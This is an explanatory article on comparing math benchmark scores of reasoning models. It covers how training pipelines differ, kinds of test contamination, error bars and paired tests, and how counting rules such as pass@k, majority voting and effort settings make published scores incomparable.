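# Comparing the Math Scores of Reasoning Models Trained in Different Ways

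## What is being compared when two models are ranked by a math score?

A math benchmark is a fixed set of mathematics problems with known answers. To score a language model, an evaluator gives it each problem, extracts the final answer from its output, and calculates the percentage of correct answers. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and researchers publish them as evidence that a new way of training works. Most of these models are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of working before the final answer.

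The percentage measures how well a finished model does on one set of problems. That result depends on the text the model learned from, the solutions it imitated, the rewards it trained on and any test problems that appeared in its training data, so ranking two models by score compares all of these at once.

### The stages of training

A training pipeline is the full sequence of stages and data that produced a model. It begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues pretraining on selected data, often math and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given solutions. This is called distillation if another model, the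 teacher, wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model attempts problems, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The most common form for math is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones.

Developers skip, repeat and reorder these stages, with large effects on some scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested five versions of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model gave 77.9% on AIME 2024, a high-school contest. Fine-tuning the base model on thousands of readable worked solutions gave 59.0%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. The team then used this model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 samples from other tasks,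 and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set, which gave 78.1%. A final round of reinforcement learning produced DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, all five versions scored between 94.2% and 97.3%.

### Two pipelines side by side

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct are small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Both were built from math-focused base models made by the Qwen team at Alibaba. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team continued pretraining its general base models, in several sizes, each on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it generated by an earlier Qwen math model. DeepSeek trained its model from the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter base, and the Qwen team used the 7-billion-parameter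 one.

After that the pipelines have little in common. DeepSeek fine-tuned its small model on the 800,000 samples from R1's own pipeline, with no reinforcement learning or other training afterward. Roughly half of the samples are math, and those average about 6,100 tokens. Calling the small model "an SFT model" leaves out that it learned from solutions by a teacher that had plenty of reinforcement learning.

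The Qwen team fine-tuned on 2.5 million step-by-step solutions, plus examples that call a Python interpreter, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. It then trained a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of a solution, and ran reinforcement learning on 66,000 problems. It chose problems that its fine-tuned models solved in two to five of eight attempts, on the reasoning that easier ones had nothing left to teach and harder ones were out of reach. The reward for each solution was

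$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1),$$

where $r_m$ is the reward model's score, $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution therefore always earns more than 0 and a wrong one always less. The reward model only decides the order within each group.

The developers reported almost equal scores for the two models. DeepSeek's scored 83.9% on MATH-500, and Qwen's scored 83.6% on MATH, the larger set of problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran both models with the same evaluation software and got less even results, which they report in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

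| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 15.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3% | 10.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4% | 41.3% |
| Minerva Math | 30.5% | 35.0% |

The smaller model leads by 2 points on MATH-500 and by 13 on AIME 2024, but trails on Minerva Math, a set of university-level quantitative problems. Even here the conditions differed, since DeepSeek's model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and Qwen's only 4,096. The AIME gap could come from the teacher, the longer working, the token limit or some mix of them, and these scores are not enough to tell which. They rule out little beyond model size as the cause of the gap, since the smaller model scored higher.

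### The benchmarks and where they stand

Six benchmarks account for most of the scores that developers and researchers quote.

| Benchmark | Size | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems | Grade-school word problems written for the dataset | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | A subset of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems | A number or expression |
| AMC | 40 in the common 2023 set | American Mathematics Competitions | A number (the contest itself is multiple choice) |
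| AIME | 30 a year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | An integer from 0 to 999 |
| HMMT | 30 per contest | Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which students organize | A number or expression |
| FrontierMath | 338 | Unpublished problems by mathematicians | A number or other object that a program can check |

Papers on reasoning models rely most on AIME. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard page from a benchmarking company, describes it as an exam for the top 5% of students on the AMC 12, given in two versions a year with 15 questions each, and puts the median human score at four to six correct. The questions get harder through each exam. Epoch AI, a research group, rates the first three at 2 on a ten-point difficulty scale and the last two at 6, about level with the harder half of an HMMT contest. In its 2025 analysis, several models scored above 95% on everything rated 5 or below,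 while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 69% on the questions rated 6. The four questions a year at that level accounted for most of the difference between the leading models' scores at the time.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own benchmark. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the problems as research-level work that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the much harder Tier 4, and was cut to 295 and 43 in June 2026 after corrections and removals. The problems are not public, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

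By late 2026 the contest benchmarks are saturated at the frontier, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the scores to separate them. GSM8K reached this point early; Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model already scored 95.2% on it in 2024. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models. Its final table, from April 2026, covers the 60 questions of 2024 and 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads it with 98.13%. The top eleven entries are within 2.5 points of each other, which is one and a half questions. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the academic platform MathArena has also retired all its competition benchmarks because of saturation and contamination.

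FrontierMath took slightly longer to saturate. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a best score of 31% in January 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the last unsolved Tier 4 problem had been solved and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. A few problems were removed between the two scores, but that can explain only a few points of the rise.

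The replacements draw on current research. MathArena's ArXivMath takes final-answer questions from new papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October 2026 edition, two months after Dekoninck and colleagues had made the benchmark harder. The best score on their ArXivLean, which asks for computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, is only 47.2%, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Epoch AI has gone further by testing models on unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68, all open in August 2026, for models to prove or disprove.

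Despite this, researchers still use the contest benchmarks to study smaller models and training methods, where scores vary widely. Among the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 0% to 53%.

### Kinds of contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems, their answers or close variants of them. It can raise a score without a matching gain in ability.

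In the simplest case, the pretraining data includes a web page with the exact test problem, often with its solution. Developers try to prevent this through decontamination, which means searching the training data for test problems and removing the matches. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or reference solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter doesn't catch paraphrases.

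Near variants of test problems are also common. Yang and colleagues found many in the training half of the MATH dataset. One training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. The team removed such problems from its training data. A model that has practised on near copies of the test has had easier preparation than one that has not, although practising on similar problems is arguably just studying.

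Training data can also contain the answers without the questions or solutions. An AIME answer key is a list of fifteen integers, and a filter that looks for the wording of questions and solutions will probably miss it. A model that has memorized the key may reach the right integer through faulty working, and a grader that checks only final answers will mark it correct.

Finally, developers can let a test influence a model without training on its problems, by choosing checkpoints (saved versions of a model) or settings according to their test scores. In a mild case, DeepSeek used AIME as its "primary validation set" in early development, and moved to larger base models after smaller ones failed to improve on it. The effect can be larger when a developer picks the best of many checkpoints. Suppose a developer scores ten equally good checkpoints once each on AIME, with a standard deviation of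 4.8 points between runs, as Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 7 points above the checkpoints' true accuracy. Averaging many runs of each checkpoint shrinks this error, but does not remove the advantage of a checkpoint that happens to suit those 30 problems.

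### Three reasons to rank models

How much any of this matters depends on what the ranking is for.

Someone choosing a model wants to know which one will solve more of their problems at a price they can pay. The models' training pipelines may differ in every respect, but the models have to be tested on the same problems, with comparable tools and budget, and each in the set-up its users would actually run. Dekoninck and colleagues come close to this by running the leading models through coding software that suits each one and publishing the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol reaches an expected 80.6% across their current benchmarks at $1.07 per problem, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon reaches 62.1% at $11.49. The test also has to resemble the work the user needs done. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined math index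 but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software one. Contamination misleads this user because a contaminated model has trained on the benchmark's problems but probably not on theirs.

Which training method works better is a causal question, so answering it requires a matched comparison, in which the base model, training problems, computing budget and evaluation are all the same. The two example models differ in nearly all of these. Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. They fine-tuned the other on R1's samples, and it scored 72.6%. The base model can't explain that gap, but the second copy learned from a teacher some twenty times its size, and the comparison doesn't count the computing used to train that teacher. The result is therefore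 good evidence for imitating a stronger model when one exists, but much weaker evidence that SFT beats reinforcement learning in general. Sharing a base model also means that both copies had the same exposure to test problems during pretraining, though a method that is better at drawing out memorized answers would still benefit more from that exposure.

Math scores can be used to predict how two models will compare on unseen mathematics even if their methods and budgets differ, as long as neither has an advantage from prior exposure to the test. Ideally, neither model has seen the problems, and the problems are a fair sample of the mathematics in question. Hochlehnert and colleagues give a case where prior exposure decides the ranking. Oat-Zero-7B was trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored 28.0% and the Instruct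 model 15.7%. On AIME 2025, Oat-Zero scored 8.8% and the Instruct model 10.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this pattern, which recurs among the models trained with reinforcement learning, as overfitting to the older test. The 2025 contest was also harder, which would pull both scores down, but Oat-Zero lost 19 points and the Instruct model lost 5. Ranking the models by their 2024 scores would have led readers to expect a clear win for Oat-Zero in 2025, when neither model clearly won.

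## How much of a score difference is chance?

Chance affects a math score in three ways. The contest organizers could have set different problems, the model could have sampled different answers to the same problems, and the developer could have ended up with a different model from the same training recipe. Published error bars usually cover only part of this variation.

### Problems and attempts

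A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model solves problem $i$ in a single attempt. The model's true accuracy on a test is the average of $p_i$ over the test's $n$ problems. An evaluator who runs the model $k$ times on each problem estimates this accuracy as the share of answers that are correct.

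A single attempt at problem $i$ scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Let $W$, the within-problem variance, be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the $n$ problems. Averaging $k$ independent attempts at each problem divides the variance by $k$, and averaging over the problems divides it by $n$ again, so the score's variance across repeated tests on the same problems is $W/(nk)$.

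With new problems, the $p_i$ change too. Write $B$ for their variance across the supply of similar problems from which the test comes, the between-problem variance. The score then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[B + \frac{W}{k}\right].$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy. Miller (2024) gives this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and treats every test as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. This approach suits a reader who wants to predict performance on other math problems. A reader who only wants to know which model does better on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, or whether another lab could reproduce a published score, can treat the problems as fixed and drop $B$.

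With one attempt per problem, $B + W$ always equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean accuracy. A model that scores 80% on 30 problems therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/30}$, or 7.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 14 points.

The benefit of more attempts depends on how the variance divides between $B$ and $W$. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the 30 problems, solves another 8 half the time and never solves the last 2. Its accuracy is 80%, $W$ is 0.067 and $B$ is 0.093.

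| Attempts per problem | Standard error, same 30 problems | Standard error, 30 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

Sixty-four attempts per problem almost eliminate the error on a fixed test, but barely help to predict the score on a new one. Predicting that score much better requires more problems. Repeated attempts help more in Miller's example, where the $p_i$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There $W$ is twice $B$, so four attempts halve the total variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

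### What a published interval covers

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 four attempts at each of 130 problems from four contests, and reported an accuracy of 91.25% ± 2.4. They calculate the variance as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/N$, where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, and define $N$ as the number of questions. But the reported ± 2.4 matches $N = 520$, the number of answers, while 130 questions would give ± 4.9. GPT-5's 55.0% ± 10.9 on 20 problems from Project Euler, a site of problems that need programming, also fits the number of answers, 80.

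Treating all 520 answers as independent also divides $B$ by the number of attempts, even though a second attempt at one problem gives no information about other problems. This makes ± 2.4 too narrow as a forecast for similar unseen problems. The right interval is between ± 2.4 and ± 4.9, and would be about ± 3.8 if $B$ and $W$ were equal. $B$ doesn't affect a rerun on the same 130 problems, so ± 2.4 is if anything too wide for that case.

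Miller warns against this kind of pooling and measured a similar effect on MGSM, a test of 250 grade-school math problems, each presented in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Treating the ten versions of each problem as related raised it to 1.62 points.

Balunovic and colleagues also checked their four-attempt scores. They sampled 100 solutions to every problem of the 2025 HMMT contest from each of four models, then divided each model's solutions into 25 evaluations of four attempts per problem. Each model's 25 scores were close together, which is good evidence that four attempts measure a model's accuracy on those 30 problems. But all 25 evaluations used the same problems, so the check leaves out the variation that $B$ describes.

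### Intervals on very small tests

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws follows a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the tests now in common use are too small for the theorem to apply. In their simulations, where they knew each model's true accuracy, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 problems.

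The rule fails most visibly for scores near 0% or 100%, and the best models now score near 100%. When Bowyer and colleagues applied it to MathArena's results on the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%. A model that solves all 15 problems gets a standard error of zero, which would mean its accuracy is known exactly, and a model that solves 14 gets an interval that ends at 106%.

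They recommend the Wilson interval for a single model with one attempt per problem. It consists of every accuracy $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

This method calculates the standard error from the candidate accuracy $p$ instead of the measured score, so the interval never shrinks to zero width and always stays between 0% and 100%. The interval is 80% to 100% for 15 correct answers out of 15, and 63% to 91% for 24 out of 30. A simple Bayesian interval, which initially treats all accuracies as equally likely, did about as well in the simulations.

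Miller recommends the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of problems. Their disagreement about smaller tests therefore matters for AIME but hardly at all for the full MATH test, which has 5,000 problems.

Neither the Wilson interval nor the simple Bayesian one accounts for several attempts per problem. Bowyer and colleagues propose a more elaborate Bayesian model for grouped questions, which gives each group its own success rate that varies around the tested model's overall accuracy. In their simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method that stayed reliable at every test size. They had in mind questions about a shared text passage, but several attempts at one math problem have the same structure.

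### Repeated runs of one model

The evaluation seed is the random number setting that determines which answers an evaluator samples from a fixed model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only this seed. They report standard deviations in score of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The top of that range, 15 points, is too high. The standard deviation of a score from 30 independent answers is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, which it reaches when every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. In their table of results over ten seeds, the largest standard deviation on either year's AIME is 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 6. The 15 points may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since a standard deviation of 4 points produces an average gap of 15 across 20 runs.

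Even the smaller figures are large enough to mislead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so two single runs of the model would differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points, nearly half of the time.

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise evaluators to do at least ten runs on small benchmarks and report the mean and standard deviation. Their averages were very unstable with one or two runs and much steadier with ten. The error falls smoothly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so ten is not a special number. For DeepSeek's small model, the error is 1.5 points after ten runs and 0.6 after 64, the number DeepSeek used. The developers of DeepScaleR, a model trained further from DeepSeek's, averaged 16 runs, while the developers of Oat-Zero reported a single run with random sampling turned off. Turning off sampling hides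 the spread between runs, but Miller points out that it can move variance from $W$ into $B$, where extra attempts cannot reduce it.

We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how much of the error ten runs can remove. A standard deviation of 4.8 points on 30 problems implies that $W$ is about 0.07, while $B + W$ at the model's average accuracy of 28.7% is 0.20. So when a single run is used to predict accuracy on new problems, about two-thirds of the variance comes from the choice of problems. After ten runs, the standard error is 1.5 points for the 2024 contest itself, but about 6.9 points for another 30 problems like it.

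### Repeated training runs

A training seed controls the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data, so each seed produces a different model. For a claim about a training method, the variance therefore includes another term, $T/m$, where $T$ is the variance in accuracy between training runs and $m$ is the number of runs. Testing one finished model more times does not reduce this term.

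Variation between training seeds can be far larger than the other sources of chance variation. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a stronger model makes the smallest edit that corrects a student model's failed solution, and the student learns from the correction. Three math-trained models that differed only in their training seed scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Resampling the answers of a single finished model typically moved its score on large tests by about 0.6 points.

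The three runs average 58.3%, with a standard error of about 14 points. A developer who had trained only the first model could have published 74.9% with a tiny error bar, which would have been accurate for that model but badly misleading about the method. Deshmukh and colleagues make the same distinction and average most of their own results over three training seeds. That is still few when one run in three can lose half its accuracy.

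Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, 2026) found a much smaller effect with a method that trains a model on its own majority answers. They scored every model on 32 attempts per problem. Three training runs reached 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% on 83 AMC problems. On AIME 2024, four runs ranged from 42.6% to 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Resampling answers from one of these models gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the training seed explains only part of the spread between runs.

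The length of training may explain the contrast. Gkountouras and colleagues made roughly 13 updates to a small set of added weights in their AMC runs, while Deshmukh and colleagues made 250 updates. The two projects also differ in method, data and models, so this explanation is a guess. Whatever the cause, a researcher cannot use an estimate of $T$ from someone else's method.

All of this matters a great deal for comparing training methods, but not for choosing between two released models, because the lucky or unlucky training run is the product a person will use. One run of each method gives no estimate of $T$, and large runs are often too expensive to repeat.

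### Two models on the same problems

Most comparisons put two models through the same test. If both find the same problems hard, an unlucky selection of problems lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the difference between the models on each problem. Miller gives the standard error of the overall difference as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

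where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. An unpaired analysis amounts to setting $r$ to zero.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct differ by 13 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. After ten runs, the gap has a standard error of only 2 points from sampling answers, so chance in sampling cannot explain it. As estimates of performance on new problems, the two scores have standard errors of about 6.9 and 5.5 points. An unpaired analysis gives the gap a standard error of 8.8 points, which leaves the lead in doubt. If the models' scores across problems have a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis reduces the standard error to 6.3 points, and the gap is just over two standard errors. Calculating the actual correlation requires the results for each problem, which is a good reason to publish them. The gap on AIME 2025 is similar,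 at 11.6 points, so a lucky set of problems is a less likely explanation.

A permutation test also estimates how often chance alone would produce a given gap, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Suppose models A and B attempt 30 problems once each. A solves 24, and B solves 20 of those 24, so they disagree on four problems. If the models were equally good, each disagreement could just as easily have gone the other way, which makes 16 equally likely patterns. In two of the 16, one model wins all four disagreements, so a gap this large would arise by chance 12.5% of the time. A's 13-point lead therefore misses the usual 5% threshold. To meet it, A would need to win six disagreements and lose none, which is a 20-point lead. With more attempts or more disagreements, a computer swaps the two models' results at random many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the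 real one.

Miller also gives a formula for calculating in advance the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold. The table applies this formula under Miller's illustrative assumptions that the models' $p_i$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5.

| Problems | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
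| 30 (one year of AIME) | 33 points | 17 points | 15 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 8.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 (full MATH test) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Miller says that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, even with no within-problem variance. That figure comes from an arithmetic error, and the stated assumptions give about 730. Either number is far more questions than any single contest has.

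Closely related models are easier to tell apart than the table suggests. Gkountouras and colleagues compared a model before and after training on the AMC problems, using a paired bootstrap. This method draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score difference. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the gain was 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +6.8. That interval is less than half as wide as the table's assumptions would give, evidently because nearly the same problems are hard for the model before and after training.

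That interval still includes zero, so AIME 2025 alone does not establish a gain. Combining it with AIME 2024 gives a gain of 4.7 points and an interval from 2.0 to 7.7. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like those based on a normal approximation, tend to be too narrow on small tests, including in paired comparisons. The combined interval would probably still exclude zero if it were widened to correct for this, but a lower limit just above zero on 30 problems would not be convincing.

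### Rank intervals

A model's rank on a leaderboard can look more definite than the score behind it, so Balunovic and colleagues print an interval for each rank. To calculate it, they run a paired permutation test between the model and every other model on the list. The model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

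GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the four contests and a rank interval of 1–4. The open model GPT OSS 120B was fourth, two points behind, but its interval of 1–7 did not rule out that it was the best. DeepSeek-V3.2 was fifth with 88.3% ± 2.6 and a rank interval of 2–8. Its accuracy interval overlaps with GPT-5's, yet the paired tests found a difference between the two models, so overlapping error bars are a poor test of whether two models differ. The rank intervals can also be wrong, because each comparison risks finding a difference that is only chance, and a long leaderboard involves many comparisons.

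Balunovic and colleagues also found that AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, another university contest, order the models similarly, with rank correlations above 0.8. They conclude that a single competition is generally a robust test. That holds for models far apart in ability, as theirs were, with HMMT accuracies from under 10% to over 90%. With a range that wide, the correlation would be high even if the order of the top three models changed with every contest.

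## Which ways of counting correct answers make scores incomparable?

The scores in the previous section all count single attempts. A developer can also give a model many attempts at each problem and count only the most common answer, or the one that a scoring function ranks highest. In its launch post for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI reported three scores on AIME 2024. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. A rival model that scored 85% could look better or worse than o1, depending on which of these scores it was compared with.

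### Four counting rules

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, which is the accuracy a user gets by asking once.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The evaluator compares every attempt with the answer key, so pass@k measures what a model can do for someone who can recognize a correct answer. That includes a programmer with a good set of tests and a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, but not a student taking AIME.

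Majority voting (cons@k or maj@k) means submitting the most frequent of k final answers. It doesn't require the answer key, so any user can do it, but it takes k times the compute of a single answer.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n solutions and a selector picks one to submit. The selector can be a separate network trained to score solutions, or the model itself. A perfect selector would reach pass@n, and a bad one can do worse than picking at random.

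Models with the same pass@1 can differ on the other scores. The example model in the previous section, which never solves 2 of its 30 problems, has a pass@1 of 80% and a pass@8 of 93%. A model that solves each problem 80% of the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@8 of practically 100%.

The mismatch can also affect comparisons with people. Epoch AI held a FrontierMath competition for teams of human experts, and one scoring method credited humans with any problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* likens this to pass@8, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini had a single attempt. Epoch AI therefore treated that score as an upper bound and put human performance at around 20–30%.

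### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator could measure pass@k by sampling k attempts and checking whether any is correct, but a single batch gives a noisy result. It is better to sample a larger number, n, count the correct attempts, c, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. If a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is correct, three of the six possible pairs exclude the correct one, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems.

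*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the measured pass@1 into $1-(1-p)^k$ consistently underestimates pass@k. For the same four attempts, this shortcut gives 0.44. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 25%, its true pass@2 is 43.8%. Over many repetitions of the four-attempt test, the formula above averages 43.8%, while the shortcut averages 39.1%.

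Pass@k rises quickly with k. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts at a problem are correct, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 works out to about 95%.

### When a majority vote helps

A vote among a model's attempts at a problem can pick the correct answer even if most of the attempts are wrong, because the correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. The table shows the chance that a vote picks the correct answer when the model is right on 40% of its attempts and ties are broken at random.

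| Wrong answers | 1 attempt | Vote of 8 | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over six values | 40% | 71% | 99.9% |
| All the same | 40% | 29% | 5% |

When the errors are scattered, each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes and the correct one wins easily. When the model keeps making the same mistake, that wrong answer gets 60% of the votes, and adding more votes makes the wrong result more certain. Pass@8 is 98% in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the wrong answers are.

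Wrong answers to arithmetic problems seem to vary enough for voting to improve accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested votes of up to 40 answers and found higher accuracy in all four language models. One model gained between 3.2 and 6.8 points on each of six benchmarks.

o1's scores suggest where voting stops helping. The scoring function found correct answers to about 1.4 more problems per 15-question exam than the vote did. On those problems, o1 was probably producing the correct answer but giving some wrong answer more often.

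### Effort, code and parallel attempts

Two pass@1 scores can still differ in how much work went into each attempt. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before answering, and some can write and run code along the way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives unusually complete results for both choices. It covers two open models with 117 and 21 billion parameters, whose effort level a user sets with a short line in the instructions. These are their pass@1 scores on AIME 2025:

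| Model and tools | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with tools | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no tools | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with tools | 57.5% | 90.4% | 98.7% |

The larger model's score nearly doubles between the least and most favorable settings. At high effort and without tools, the two models are less than a point apart, but comparing the smaller model's high-effort score with the larger model's medium-effort score would make the smaller one look almost 12 points better.

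Tools add 22.5 points to the larger model's score at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort, partly because the high-effort score is already 92.5% without tools. Code also replaces some of the long working that a model would otherwise do in text. Many AIME problems involve counting the objects that meet some condition, which a short program can often do by checking every case.

In its launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter, and 100% with a majority vote over eight answers. OpenAI cautioned that computer access makes the exam meaningfully easier and that readers should not compare these results with those of models without tools. The main AIME chart in the gpt-oss model card, published four months later, nevertheless includes o3-mini, which OpenAI had tested without tools. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote and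 refers readers to the gpt-oss scores without tools.

Effort labels also make scores hard to compare, because each developer decides what "high" means. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to translate advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean, warns against treating the labels as equal amounts of computing. It reran four models at effort levels below their main settings. Fable 5 hardly changed and Opus 5 lost a little, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost a substantial part of their verified results. Lowering every model's effort can therefore change the ranking.

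More effort also does not help on every problem. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on AIME 2026 and three benchmarks outside mathematics. At medium effort, one model, Inkling, solved 21 science questions that it had missed at low effort but missed 5 that it had solved, a net gain of 16. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Some such losses are due to chance, and they were less common on AIME and the science test than on longer tasks. The extra cost was more consistent than the benefit. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

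A product can also run parallel attempts internally. When xAI released Grok 4, it sold a "Heavy" version that runs several agents on the same question. Scientific American reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with parallel agents. Because the Heavy version returns one answer, a developer can correctly call its score pass@1, even though several agents work on each question.

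### The Grok 3 charts

xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, a week after that year's AIME. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports 93.3% on the new contest, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The dispute was over the scores that xAI compared this with. According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee pointed out that the charts set Grok's majority-vote results against an 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort. That figure came from MathArena, which averages single attempts.

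| Model | AIME 2025, single attempts | AIME 2025, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in the comparison |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

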